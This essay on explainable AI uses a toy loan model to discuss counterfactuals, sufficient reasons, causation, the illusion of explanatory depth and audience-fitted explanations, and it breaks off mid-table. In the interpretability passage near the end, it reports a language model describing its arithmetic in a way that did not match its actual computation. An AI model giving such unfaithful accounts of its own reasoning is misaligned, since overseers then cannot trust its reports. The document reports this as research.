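So a set is sufficient exactly when it shares a feature with every reversing set. We only need to check the minimal reversing sets, because every reversing set contains one. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore the minimal sets that share a feature with every "why not" explanation. Swapping the two kinds of set in this argument proves the other half.

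In Ana's case, a set that contains a feature from each of {income} and {missed payment} must include both features, which together are her sufficient reason. The applicant with an income of 25, a missed payment and no guarantor is a better test because this applicant has two sufficient reasons. A higher income alone would get the applicant approved, and so would a clean record together with a guarantor. The "why not" explanations are therefore {income} and {missed payment, guarantor}. The minimal sets that contain a feature from each are {income, missed payment} and {income, guarantor}, which match the sufficient reasons we found earlier.

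The result can also reveal mistakes. Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a decision tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip an article. It predicts "skips" if the article is long, or if it is short, continues an old discussion and has an unknown author. Otherwise it predicts "reads". For a short article by a known author that starts a new discussion, they say the only sufficient reason is that it is short and starts a new discussion. But there are two "why not" explanations, because the prediction would change if the length changed, or if the discussion and the author both changed. The length and the author together include a feature from each explanation, so being short and having a known author is a second sufficient reason.

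"Why not" explanations give Ana incomplete advice. They show that a different income would help, but not that she needs £40,000. They also omit the option of finding a guarantor and earning £3,000 more, because changing her income alone could be enough. Yet a pay rise of £3,000 may be within her reach when one of £8,000 is not. This is a good reason to give her several counterfactuals with their values, as Wachter and colleagues recommend.

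### Whether counterfactuals explain anything without an equation

White and d'Avila Garcez (2021) argue in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* that a list of such alternatives falls well short of an explanation. They rely on the philosopher James Woodward's account, in which explaining an outcome requires both the facts of the case and a generalisation about how the outcome would change if we intervened on its causes. Intervening on a cause means changing it from outside in a way that could affect the outcome only through that cause.

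White and d'Avila Garcez give the example of Mr Jones, who earns $32,000 and would have got his loan if he had earned $35,000. This explanation doesn't tell him whether the model ignores salary until it reaches exactly $35,000, or whether $34,000 would have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA. He also doesn't learn which features mattered most or how they interact. White and d'Avila Garcez ask us to imagine physicists offering a few such statements as an explanation instead of looking for the governing equation.

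The objection applies to Ana's case. "The model would have approved you with an income of 40" is true of the bank's model, but it would also be true of a model that approved everyone with an income of 40 or more and ignored everything else. Correcting a wrongly recorded missed payment would get Ana the loan under the bank's model but would make no difference under the other one.

White and d'Avila Garcez had already built a method that supplies an equation. In White and d'Avila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, they call it CLEAR, and it works as follows:

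1. Change one feature at a time, keeping the others fixed, and record the value at which the model's decision changes.
2. Generate 50,000 artificial cases and label them with the model.
3. Select about 200 of these between the original case and the nearest points just past the decision boundary, with a balance of different outputs.
4. Fit an equation to them that passes through the original case. It can include squared terms and interactions between features.
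5. Use the equation to estimate the changes found in step 1, and report the errors.

In one example, a network gave a patient a 0.69 probability of diabetes. CLEAR's equation implied that the probability would fall to 0.5 if the patient's glucose, on a standardised scale, were 0.512 lower. The required drop was actually 0.557, so the equation's error was 0.045.

This is a stricter standard of fidelity than whether an equation gives the same outputs as the model, because an equation can agree with the model on nearly every case and still be wrong about how far an applicant is from a different decision. White and d'Avila Garcez compared CLEAR with LIME on 100 test cases from each of five datasets, and repeated each experiment 20 times. The table gives the percentage of estimated changes with an error below 0.25. In the last column, the data used to fit the equation also included the changes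 found in step 1.

| Dataset | LIME | CLEAR | CLEAR, also fitted to the changes from step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 26% | 80% | 80% |
| Iris flowers | 30% | 80% | 99.8% |
| Diabetes | 20% | 57% | 77% |
| Credit-card default | 12% | 39% | 55% |
| Breast cancer | 14% | 54% | 81% |

The last column favors CLEAR because the equations are tested on points used to fit them. In the middle column, which is a fairer comparison, CLEAR still beats LIME by 27 to 54 percentage points. White and d'Avila Garcez admit that LIME wasn't designed for this test, but argue that the test is appropriate for anyone who accepts Woodward's account.

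The credit-card results are the most relevant to Ana, and they are poor for both methods. LIME's equations put more than 94% of the test cases in the right class but estimated only 12% of the changes accurately. Without the extra data, CLEAR also estimated most of the changes inaccurately. A customer who used such an equation to work out how much more she needed to earn would often get a misleading answer. She would do better with a counterfactual checked on the model itself, even without an equation.

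So how strong the objection is depends on the question. One tested counterfactual can fully answer "What change would get me approved?", because no generalisation is needed. Wachter and colleagues also deliberately kept their explanations brief so that people could use them without understanding the model's logic. Someone who asks why the model refused Ana rather than approving her wants to know more about how the features combined. White and d'Avila Garcez are mainly concerned with this kind of understanding, but they accept that a bank customer may want much less of it than a data scientist.

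Counterfactuals can also explain more together than each does alone. If the bank gives Ana both of her "why not" explanations and assures her that there are no others, she can work out her sufficient reason without seeing the formula. She needs the assurance because a third "why not" explanation might add another feature to that reason. The bank can find one counterfactual with a single successful search, but to show that the list is complete, it needs a proof or a check of every possible input.

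### Causes and calculations

Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, treats completeness and truth about causes as separate requirements. Baron uses Woodward's test, under which one variable directly causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second while the remaining variables stayed fixed. If changing Ana's income alone would reverse the decision, her income was a cause of it. If reversing it would require changing several features together, we can treat those features as a single variable and apply the test to that. A correct counterfactual explanation therefore always identifies some cause of the output.

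The list may leave out other factors, though, because the search keeps only the nearest alternatives. When income is scaled by 10, the nearest change to Ana's file is a pay rise, so a bank that reports only that change will leave out the missed payment. Baron imagines a bank that deliberately defines distance so that a change of race always counts as further away than any other change. If the model refused an applicant because of his race, he would never see race on the list. The law-school example shows that this can also happen unintentionally. The same network scored all the students, but only the counterfactuals for the black students changed their race and showed that it mattered.

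Baron proposes giving people a searchable list of all the causes, along with a shorter list of changes they could realistically make. He leaves open whether anyone could compute the full list for a large model.

The full list also needs a stricter definition than Baron's, which counts a feature as part of a cause if it isn't a cause on its own but is one in combination with others. Suppose again that the file has a field for the red sticker, which the formula multiplies by zero. Changing the sticker and raising Ana's income to 40 would together reverse the decision, so the sticker would count as part of a cause. We can exclude it by requiring that every change in the combination be necessary, since the pay rise works without the sticker change. The guarantor still counts, because an income of 35 would get Ana approved only with one. The bank should list the guarantor together with the extra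 £3,000, or Ana may think that a guarantor is enough.

Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, denies that a model's inputs, strictly speaking, cause its outputs. A trained model is a mathematical function, so its output depends on its input as a sum depends on the numbers we add. The causes are in the computer doing the calculation. Buijsman supports this with an argument about software in general. We can say that a computer has run a program wrongly, which would make no sense if the program were just whatever happens inside that computer.

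He still accepts much of Woodward's approach. We can ask how the output would change if the input changed, and the easiest way to find out is to run the model again. We can also ask how the function would differ if the developers had chosen other training data. For example, facial-recognition systems were less accurate for people with darker skin because the training data contained mostly lighter-skinned faces, and adding more varied data reduced the gap.

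Without causes, however, it is harder to rule out backwards explanations, such as explaining Ana's income by her refusal. One proposed answer is that an input determines a single output, whereas many inputs could lead to the same output. Buijsman thinks that counterfactual methods undermine this answer. Once we choose a distance, such a method can start from a desired output and return one particular input. On the scale of 10, it would start from "approve" and return an income of 40 for Ana.

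Buijsman's own answer is that a program has an order of execution. It reads the input before it calculates the output, and overwriting the output by hand would leave the input unchanged. He doesn't extend this to every explanation in machine learning. For example, a theorem shows that, except in special cases, no classifier can satisfy three common definitions of fairness at once. The theorem explains why developers have to trade these definitions off, but it has no order of execution.

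Baron and Buijsman would check a counterfactual about Ana in the same way, by running the model on another file. Their views differ when a computer malfunctions. Suppose a faulty memory chip turned a score of 32 into 22. An explanation of the function would correctly show that the model approves the applicant, but it would not explain the refusal letter. To explain the letter, we would have to look at the causes in the machine.

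### Changing the file and changing a life

Someone can delete the missed payment from Ana's file and run the model again, but Ana can't go back and make the payment. Baron distinguishes the causes of a model's output from the causal links between features in the world and from what a person can control. A counterfactual explanation gives information about the output, but using it as advice also requires knowing the other two.

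White and d'Avila Garcez report an argument by Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021) that counterfactual methods often give poor advice because they ignore how acting to change one feature can change others. For example, an applicant with an income of 28, no missed payment and no guarantor is two points short of approval. The model would approve the same file with an income of 30. But if she changes jobs to earn the extra £2,000, goes a month without pay in between and misses a payment, she scores 20, lower than before. The counterfactual was correct about the model, but it assumed that her payment record would stay the same.

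Karimi and colleagues would instead search for the set of actions that takes the least effort, using a causal model of the person's circumstances to predict how each action would change the file. White and d'Avila Garcez agree with the criticism but note that this solution is of limited use because we rarely know the true causal model.

Wachter and colleagues did without a causal model partly because they thought it would be extremely hard to build an accurate one and explain it to the public. They also wanted people to be able to use counterfactuals to check their data for mistakes, and for that it makes sense to change one entry and leave the rest alone. If the bank wrongly recorded Ana's missed payment, correcting the entry won't alter her income. This defence works when someone is contesting a decision, but it is weak when they want advice.

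Wachter and colleagues trained a network to score the risk of diabetes. One of their counterfactuals for a patient was that her risk score would be 0.51 if her insulin level two hours after a test were 154.3. She could use this to check whether the laboratory had recorded her insulin level correctly. But the counterfactual describes the model's prediction, so it doesn't follow that a drug that brought her insulin to that level would make her healthier. The researchers accept that medical professionals choosing a treatment may need a causal model.

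Not everyone can take an action that would change their prediction. Many methods let users rule out impossible changes, such as getting younger. This improves the advice, but it can remove from the explanation a feature that helped cause the decision, such as age or race. A bank should therefore keep its list of possible actions separate from its list of reasons.

### When the model changes

Advice also has to remain valid when the model changes. Wachter and colleagues say the help they offer is based on the current model, but Ana may need a year to increase her income, and the bank may have retrained the model by then.

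The nearest counterfactual is especially vulnerable to changes in the model because the search stops at the smallest sufficient pay rise. An income of 40 gives Ana a score of exactly 30, the minimum she needs. The next table shows what would happen to her under some possible new versions of the model if she raised her income to 40 as advised, if the bank removed the missed payment from her file, or if she earned a little more than 40. In every case she has no guarantor.

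| New version of the model | Income of 40, missed payment | Income of 32, no missed payment | Income of 43, missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 30, approved | 32, approved | 33, approved |
| Deducts 5 for a missed payment | 35, approved | 32, approved | 38, approved |
| Deducts 12 for a missed payment | 28, refused | 32, approved | 31, approved |
| Raises the threshold to 33 | 30, refused | 32, refused | 33, approved |

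An income of £43,000 gets Ana the loan under all four versions, but she would have to earn £3,000 more than the £40,000 that is the nearest change. If the bank tells her only the nearest change, it decides for her that she prefers an easier target to a safer one. If the bank deducts only five points in the new version, an income of £35,000 would be enough.

Retraining makes the advice out of date, but the explanation of the original refusal still holds because it is about the old version. The bank can state which version of the model its advice applies to and promise to honour that advice for a fixed period. If it can't promise this, it should tell Ana that a higher income would have got her the loan last time but may not be enough next time.

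## Deciding when to stop asking why, according to Gilpin and colleagues

Ana can follow any answer the bank gives her with another question. If a clerk tells her that the model refused her partly because of a missed payment, she can ask why a missed payment matters, and then why the bank's old loans made it matter. In 2018 Gilpin and colleagues, six computer scientists at MIT, proposed a test for when to stop. If someone can phrase what they want to know about an algorithm as a why-question, they have their answer "when you can no longer keep asking why".

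The test takes up one sentence of their survey, and they don't try it on an example. Applied to the loan model, it might go like this:

1. Why did the model refuse Ana? Because her score is 22 and the threshold is 30.
2. Why is her score 22? Because her income is 32 and she has a missed payment, which costs 10.
3. Why does a missed payment cost 10? Because that deduction best fitted the old loans the bank used for training.
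4. Why did the bank use those loans? Because an analyst chose them, leaving out earlier ones that were only on paper.

Ana could go on to ask why the earlier records were only on paper, but she would then be asking about the bank's filing rather than her refusal.

### Reasons, and why they are reasons

The philosopher Skow (2017), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, offers a way to find where the subject changes. A first-level reason is a reason why an event happened. A second-level reason is a reason why something else is a reason for the event. If somebody strikes a match and it lights, the striking is a first-level reason. The oxygen in the room is a second-level reason, because without it the striking would not have lit the match.

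The oxygen is also a first-level reason, since it helped to light the match, but not every second-level reason is also a first-level one. In another of Skow's examples, Jill throws a rock at a window and Joan catches the rock. Joan's catch is a reason why the window is intact. It is a reason only because Jill threw the rock, yet nobody would say that the window is intact because Jill threw the rock.

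Skow thinks laws of nature are like Jill's throw. A rock dropped from a height of one metre hits the ground at about 4.4 metres per second. The height d is a reason for the speed s. The law s = √(2gd), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, is the reason why the height is a reason. On this view, Hempel and Oppenheim were wrong to count the law among the reasons for the event.

In Ana's case, the formula corresponds to the law. Her income and her missed payment are first-level reasons for the refusal. The ten-point deduction and the threshold are second-level reasons, because they make a missed payment at that income a reason for refusal. The second answer in the chain combines facts about Ana with a fact about the formula, so the subject changes halfway through that answer. The later answers explain how the deduction came to be ten points.

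The bank can still put the formula in its letter. Skow distinguishes an answer to a question from a good response to it. If Sally asks whether Caleb is coming to the party, "He's sick" is a good response, although strictly the only answers are "yes" and "no". It also deals with the question she would have asked next. Telling Ana that she has a missed payment, and that it lowers her score by ten points, does the same.

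Lawler (2018) disputes Skow's conclusion in *Levels of reasons why and answers to why-questions*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lawler accepts that there are two levels but thinks laws still belong in the answer. In *Reasons Why*, a review of Skow's book of the same name, Pincock (2017) defends James Woodward, whom Skow accuses of confusing the levels. Woodward thinks one thing causes another only if some regularity connects them, so he has a principled reason to include the regularity in the answer.

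The loan model raises a further difficulty because the ten-point deduction is a number stored in the bank's computer, not one fixed by a law of nature. If it had been two, Ana would have scored 30 and got the loan. Skow holds that the reasons for an event are its causes, so the stored number seems to be a first-level reason too, like the oxygen. The analyst's choice of loans may be a more distant reason. Skow's levels help the bank see which question each reply answers, but they don't establish where the reasons for the refusal end.

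### Why a missed payment should count

Gilpin and colleagues separate "why" questions from "why should" questions, which they connect with research on programs that plan actions and explain their plans. Someone who asks "Why should a missed payment count?" wants a justification and assumes that a missed payment should count. That assumption may be false, and the formula can't show whether it is.

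The training procedure picks the deduction that best fits the old loans. It would pick the same deduction even if a fault in the bank's own payment system had caused the missed payments, or if the law forbade lenders to use them. A good fit shows only that missed payments went together with default among past borrowers. To justify the deduction, the bank also has to defend two claims that nothing in the model bears on: that it is fair to judge Ana by what those borrowers did, and that avoiding bad debts is worth turning away some people who would have repaid.

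Even someone who knew the model's output for all 404 possible inputs would not know whether it should give those outputs.

Skow's levels may not fit "why should" questions either. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an objection by Väyrynen, who considers why someone ought to shovel the snow from a neighbour's pavement. The person's ability to shovel it allows other facts to be reasons for doing so, but it may not be a reason at either level. The bank's legal permission to use payment records seems similar. It doesn't count in favour of the deduction, but without it the bank's other reasons wouldn't count.

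### People who stop too soon

"Can no longer keep asking why" could mean that the questioner has run out of questions. The test would then depend on how well people think they understand something, which they often misjudge.

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people overestimate how well they understand mechanisms, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale and rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, tried a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they wrote their explanations than before. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for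 facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

Skeptophilia's blog post *The illusion of understanding* (2015), which quotes the paper, reports that the effect also appeared in people with less education than the original Yale students. The effect shrank but did not disappear when the researchers warned participants that they would have to explain the items. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that the illusion may be useful because it "terminates potentially inexhaustible searches for ever-deeper understanding". If so, people stop asking why well before they reach the end of an explanation.

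In three later studies reported in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, people who tried to explain how a zip works also lowered their ratings of how well they understood the formation of snow. This casts doubt on the usual account of the illusion, that trying to explain something reveals the gaps in one's knowledge of it. Explaining may instead make people more modest in general.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people using explanations of a model that predicted the risk of loan default from seven features. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Participants played private lenders. They saw 16 loan requests at a time in a spreadsheet, with each cell coloured by its Shapley value. They explored the spreadsheet freely, wrote down how they thought the model worked, answered eight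 questions about its predictions, and saw their results. The researchers supervised 40 people by video and recruited another 107 online, who also saw the predictions without any explanation first.

| Stage | Supervised: average rating out of 7 | Online: average rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
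| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online group felt that the explanations had helped, but on average they got only 2.66 of the eight questions right, compared with 1.86 for guessing. The supervised group did little better, averaging 2.85. Writing an explanation significantly lowered the supervised group's ratings but not the online group's, which fell only after people saw their results, perhaps partly because they were disappointed with a low score.

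Chromik and colleagues also summarise Rozenblit and Keil's explanation of the illusion. One reason is that people find it hard to imagine what a complete explanation of a mechanism would look like, whereas they know when they have named a capital city. Another is that people who can name a system's main parts tend to assume they know how it works. Ana could easily make this mistake after learning that she has a "score" of 22.

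*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people who trust an authority may mistake its shallow explanations for deep ones. Ana may therefore ask fewer questions about a letter from the bank than about the same words from a friend.

### Questions that never run out

The test could instead mean that no further why-question exists. Then nobody may ever pass it, because each answer can prompt another question. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that scientific explanations are always incomplete, since most events have many causes and each cause works only under certain conditions. An account of the history of the bank's records would be incomplete for the same reason.

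One reply is that where to stop depends on context. As van Fraassen argued, someone who asks why may want a cause, a justification or a purpose, among other things. If Ana wants to know which entries on her file led to the refusal, "a missed payment and an income of 32" is a complete answer. If she then asks why a missed payment lowers her score by ten points, she is asking a new question, which doesn't make the first answer incomplete. An auditor investigating how the bank built the model also has to examine the training data and the analyst's choice, but probably doesn't need to know why the old records were on paper.

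This reply addresses the regress but not the illusion. Ana might stop asking because she has what she wanted or because she wrongly thinks she does, and the bank couldn't tell which. The bank needs a way to judge the explanation that doesn't depend on how satisfied she feels.

### Interpretability and completeness

Gilpin and colleagues provide such a measure elsewhere in the survey, where they judge explanations by interpretability and completeness. An interpretable explanation describes a system's internals simply enough for the user to follow, in words meaningful to that user. A complete explanation describes the system accurately, and it is more complete if it lets someone anticipate what the system will do in more situations, which we can count for the loan model.

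| What the bank tells Ana | Possible inputs whose outcome she can work out |
|---|---|
| Her score was 22 and she needed 30 | 1 |
| The model refuses anyone with an income of 32 and a missed payment | 2 |
| The whole formula and the threshold | 404 |
| The formula, the threshold and the choice of training data | 404 |

The count stops rising once Ana has the formula and threshold. So if the question is what this version of the model does, the chain of why questions ends at a point that doesn't depend on her curiosity or confidence. The training data may still matter to an auditor, or to someone who wants to guess what the next version will do.

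Hardly anyone could use a complete explanation of a large network such as ResNet, which has 50 million parameters and performs 10 billion operations per image. Gilpin and colleagues therefore see a trade-off: the most accurate explanations are hard to understand, and the easiest ones often don't help people predict what the system will do. The loan model mostly avoids this trade-off because it is small, and its formula is both complete and easy to read. In slides from 2020, Leilani Gilpin, the survey's first author, still listed as an open question whether anyone can prove that the trade-off exists.

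Gilpin and colleagues recommend judging an explanation method at several levels of detail. For the loan model, the levels could be the rule that mentions only missed payments, the rule that also mentions income, and the full formula. A system could start with a short rule and let people ask for more detail.

A simple description can mislead people. Gilpin and colleagues cite Herman's warning that people judging explanations are biased towards simple ones, so researchers who rely on those judgements may build systems that are persuasive rather than transparent. Gilpin and colleagues call it "fundamentally unethical" to use a simplified description to increase trust when users can't understand its limitations. They think it worse if somebody has optimised the description to hide a system's undesirable attributes.

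A bank could do this without meaning to. Suppose it tries two letters and keeps the one that draws fewer complaints. That letter might give the missed payment as the only reason, because that is easy to follow and hard to argue with. Ana would then wrongly conclude that a pay rise couldn't help her.

### Three classes of explanation

The survey sorts explanation methods for deep networks into three classes and suggests different tests for each. It gives a question for the first two classes, and the table's question for the third, explanation-producing systems, is inferred from their design.

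| Class | Question | Examples | Suggested tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations of processing | Why does this input lead to this output? | Proxy models, salience maps | Completeness compared with the model or on a substitute task |
| Explanations of representations | What information does the network contain? | Studies of layers, single units and combinations of units | Completeness on a substitute task; ability to detect biases |
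| Explanation-producing systems | What account of its own behaviour can the system give? | Networks that show where they direct attention or write out reasons | Human evaluation; ability to detect biases |

**Explanations of processing** resemble a record of the steps a program took. LIME produces explanations of this kind, and its proxy models can be checked for fidelity. A salience map highlights the parts of an input that most affected the output. To check one, researchers can cover each part of a picture in turn, record how much the output changes, and compare the results with the map. This is slow, but it would show whether the snow behind a husky affected the label "wolf".

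Gilpin and colleagues are less careful about this class when they summarize their scheme. They say the methods in this class offer a justification that can build trust, though they admit it doesn't represent the underlying decision process. Using such a justification to build trust comes close to the practice they call unethical, unless users also learn how far the explanation departs from the model.

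**Explanations of representations** are like descriptions of a program's data structures. ResNet's billions of operations are organised into about 100 layers, which gives researchers fewer things to study. They can test what a layer contains by using it for another task. In one experiment, a layer from a network trained to recognise everyday objects also helped distinguish bird species. A method called network dissection measures how well a single unit detects labelled things such as objects, textures and colours.

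Concept activation vectors look for combinations of units that correspond to a human concept. To test the method, researchers trained several versions of a network on pictures with the class name printed over them. The printed names were more reliable in some training sets than in others, so some networks learned to depend on them. A faithful method should find strong activity for the printed text in those networks and weak activity in the rest.

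This class answers a "what" question, so the stopping test doesn't apply to it directly. It can still supply words for answering a why-question. For example, "Because a unit that detects snow was active" is easier to follow than a list of pixels, provided that the unit does detect snow and affected the label.

**Explanation-producing systems** are networks that developers design to be easier to explain. Some learn from human-written explanations to add a "because" sentence to each output. Suggested tests include comparing these sentences with ones people wrote, and comparing the parts of a picture a network attends to with the parts people look at. Gilpin and colleagues point out a weakness in judging such systems by how reasonable their explanations seem. An unreasonable sentence could mean either that the decision was bad or only that the sentence described it badly, and a reasonable one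 could hide a bad rule. In one system they describe, the network writes its explanation after it has chosen an answer.

Gilpin and colleagues found fewer methods for explaining representations than for the other classes, and attributed this to the difficulty of evaluating them. Later work on language models has made this class more useful. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a second network to break a layer's activity down into more features than the layer has units, with only a few active at once. These features were easier to interpret than the units. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found millions of such features in the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in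 unrelated conversations, which showed that the feature affected its output.

Researchers can now use features to answer some why-questions about single outputs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas were active in the computation that led to "Austin", and when the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Their method provided satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also traces features through a replacement model that imitates the original, so, as with any proxy, the explanation may not be faithful to the original model.

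The same research gives an example of a reasonable explanation that doesn't match the process. When the model was asked how it had added 36 and 59, its answer was the school method of carrying the one. The features showed that one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit.

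## Fitting the answer to its audience, according to Carvalho and colleagues

Carvalho and colleagues think that one prediction can have several explanations, and that the best one depends on the audience and its needs. Gilpin and colleagues, by contrast, measure how complete an explanation is without considering who will read it.

They picture explanation as a pipeline:

1. Data X go into a black-box model, which is one whose workings the user can't see.
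2. The model returns a prediction, ŷ = f(X).
3. An explanation method, which is itself an algorithm, produces an explanation, e(ŷ).
4. The explanation reaches the end user.

The notation e(ŷ) is a little careless because it makes the explanation depend on the prediction alone. Ana and an applicant with an income of 12 and a clean record get the same prediction for different reasons, so the method must also use the input. The pipeline also has no step for the user to ask a question, which is odd for a survey that adopts Miller's definition of an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Ana can't specify whether she is comparing herself with Ben or with Cara, so software built this way has to assume one or the other.

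Carvalho and colleagues treat interpretability as the goal and explanations as the tools for reaching it. They take this distinction from *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), a thesis on how to assess explanation methods.

### Correct answers and good answers

Carvalho and colleagues take their preference for fitting the answer to the audience from Kim (2018), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*. Kim divides theories of explanation into non-pragmatic ones, in which an explanation is the correct answer to a why-question whether or not anyone understands it, and pragmatic ones, in which it is a good answer for someone to give to a particular audience.

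Kim imagines a small boy who asks a biomedical researcher why his brother has Down's syndrome. The researcher hands him a scientific paper about chromosome 21. On a non-pragmatic theory, the boy now has an explanation, even though he can't understand it. A pragmatic theorist would say that the researcher hasn't explained anything to him.

People who hold a non-pragmatic theory usually think each event has one true explanation, while pragmatic theories allow several. Carvalho and colleagues call this multiplicity of explanations the "Rashomon effect", after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same crime. The name is slightly misleading because the witnesses contradict one another, whereas Ana's missed payment and her income of 32 are consistent with each other, and a clerk could mention either.

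Carvalho and colleagues, like Kim, prefer the pragmatic theory because the demand for explainable AI comes mostly from what users can legitimately expect, and an explanation that users don't understand is no use to them. They conclude that the goal is to make the audience understand the reasoning behind a prediction rather than to give the most correct answer.

This argument shows that an explanation has to be understandable. It doesn't show that a false explanation will do if people understand it. Kim recognises the danger. If the only aim were to make cancer specialists trust a diagnostic program, he asks, why not give them a hypnotising explanation? To exclude such cases he proposes a "grasp-ability test". An explanation is good to the extent that the audience understands it, which requires that

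- the audience can answer relevant questions about what would have happened if things had been different,
- the explanation is reasonably accurate about how the AI works, and
- the audience's right answers aren't lucky guesses, which one can check by asking several questions.

Carvalho and colleagues borrow Kim's distinction between the two theories but leave out this test when they present it.

"Reasonably accurate" is a loose standard, and how much inaccuracy we can tolerate depends on what the audience will do with the explanation. Kim calls a picture of humans descending from apes strictly incorrect, but accepts it for explaining evolution to a young child. It is unlikely to harm the child. A similar simplification for Ana would be "The model refuses people who have missed a payment." This is false, since the model approved Cara, and believing it might stop Ana from applying again after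 a pay rise.

### What makes an explanation good

Carvalho and colleagues collect two lists of desirable properties. The first, from work by Marko Robnik-Šikonja and colleagues, has four properties of explanation methods and nine of individual explanations. The four are the form of explanation a method can produce, such as rules or numbers; how much it relies on the model's internals; how many types of model it works on; and how much computing it requires. Methods that rely heavily on a model's internals tend to work on fewer types of model.

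| Property | What it measures | Example from the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How well the explanation predicts new cases | Whether a rule about missed payments predicts who will repay |
| Fidelity | How well it matches the model's predictions | "Refuse if there is a missed payment" matches 222 of 404 |
| Consistency | How alike the explanations are for two models with similar predictions | A model that used only income could also refuse Ana, but would need a different explanation |
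| Stability | How alike the explanations are for similar inputs | The reasons would be much the same if Ana earned 33 |
| Comprehensibility | How well people understand it | "A missed payment" is easier to follow than "a weight of evidence of 1.39" |
| Certainty | Whether it reflects how confident the model is | The loan model gives a score but no confidence |
| Importance | Whether it shows which features mattered most | "A missed payment and an income of 32" doesn't rank the two |
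| Novelty | Whether it reflects how unlike the training data the input is | An income of 100, if no past borrower earned more than 60 |
| Representativeness | How many inputs it covers | Ana's sufficient reason covers 2 of 404 |

Carvalho and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to measure all of these, or how useful each one is. They also consider high stability "always desirable", unless a small change in the input greatly changes the prediction. The loan model is a counterexample. An applicant with an income of 30, a missed payment and no guarantor has one sufficient reason for refusal: the income together with the missed payment. If the income is 29, the model still refuses, but the income together with the lack of a guarantor is now a second sufficient reason. A method that gave both applicants the same explanation would be more stable, but it would get one of them wrong.

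The second list gives traits that make explanations human-friendly, drawn from Miller's survey of the social sciences. People like explanations that are contrastive, selective, fitted to the social setting, focused on abnormal causes, truthful, consistent with what they already believe, and general enough to cover many events.

Miller found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes out of a great many, and cognitive biases affect their choice. They also don't need the whole causal chain, so most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball stops without tracing the causes back to the Big Bang. People find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying as the reason for an event unless they also hear what causes the generalisation. If the bank told Ana that the model refuses half of all applicants with a missed payment, she would probably still want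 to know why it refused her.

Miller found that explanations are social, meaning that people fit them to what they think the listener already believes. He illustrates this with an imagined conversation about his program for classifying small creatures. A user asks why it labelled a picture "spider" and not "beetle", and the program mentions the eight legs. The user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, then objects that an octopus can have eight too. The program replies that its job is only to classify arthropods. To hold such a conversation, a program has to keep track of what it has told the user and what the user may have inferred.

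Carvalho and colleagues give another reason for brevity, citing research that suggests people can hold about seven items in mind at once. They doubt that anyone can take in a whole model with more than five parameters, a limit the loan model just meets.

The human-friendly traits often conflict. Suppose about a quarter of applicants have a missed payment and Ana's income is ordinary. The missed payment is then the more abnormal cause, so a letter giving only one reason would include it and omit her income. But if Ana is sure she has always paid on time, an explanation consistent with her beliefs would have to omit the missed payment. Carvalho and colleagues acknowledge that fitting an explanation to people's beliefs can make it less truthful.

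### Whether a good explanation can be false

Their remarks about truth seem to conflict. They say that the most correct answer isn't the goal and that selectivity matters more than truthfulness, but also that an explanation with low fidelity is "essentially useless". If truth matters less than brevity, it is hard to see why a short explanation that misdescribes the model should be useless.

We can reconcile these statements if every answer must be true and the audience determines which true answer to give. Carvalho and colleagues come close to saying this. When they rank selectivity above truthfulness, they are explaining why an explanation can leave out part of the truth, which is different from saying something false. Their example of a refused mortgage also supports this reading, since a customer may want only the two main reasons, while a legal case may require all the factors. The two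 reasons should be among those factors.

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, would reject this reading. He argues that the field should aim for understanding and stop requiring explanations to be true, because nobody can meet that requirement for many black-box models. He says we could not understand a deep network's individual decisions even if we had its training data and every weight. Scientists often learn from idealised models that are literally false, which the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls "felicitous falsehoods", and Páez thinks proxy models can help in the same way.

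Páez is right that we may never have a true and readable account of everything a large network does, but a true answer to one question about it is easier to find. For example, if an engineer covers the snow in a photograph and the label changes from "wolf" to "husky", the engineer can truthfully say that the network would have given another label without the snow. Páez also points out that many networks are random, but the randomness he describes is in choosing data, training and evaluation. A trained network can still return the same output each time for the same input.

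A proxy can also meet the requirement if people state the range it covers, as Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend. For example, it is true that among applicants with incomes from 30 to 34, the model refuses exactly those with a missed payment.

Another of Páez's arguments supports fitting explanations to their audience. A science student can expect to become an expert and master the best explanations in the field, but nobody expects a doctor or parole officer who uses a model to become a computer scientist. Likewise, the bank can't treat its letter to Ana as a first lesson that later ones will correct, because it may be the only explanation she gets.

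### The applicant, the developer and the auditor

To test the reading, suppose that three people want an explanation of Ana's refusal.

| Reader | What the reader wants to know | A suitable answer |
|---|---|---|
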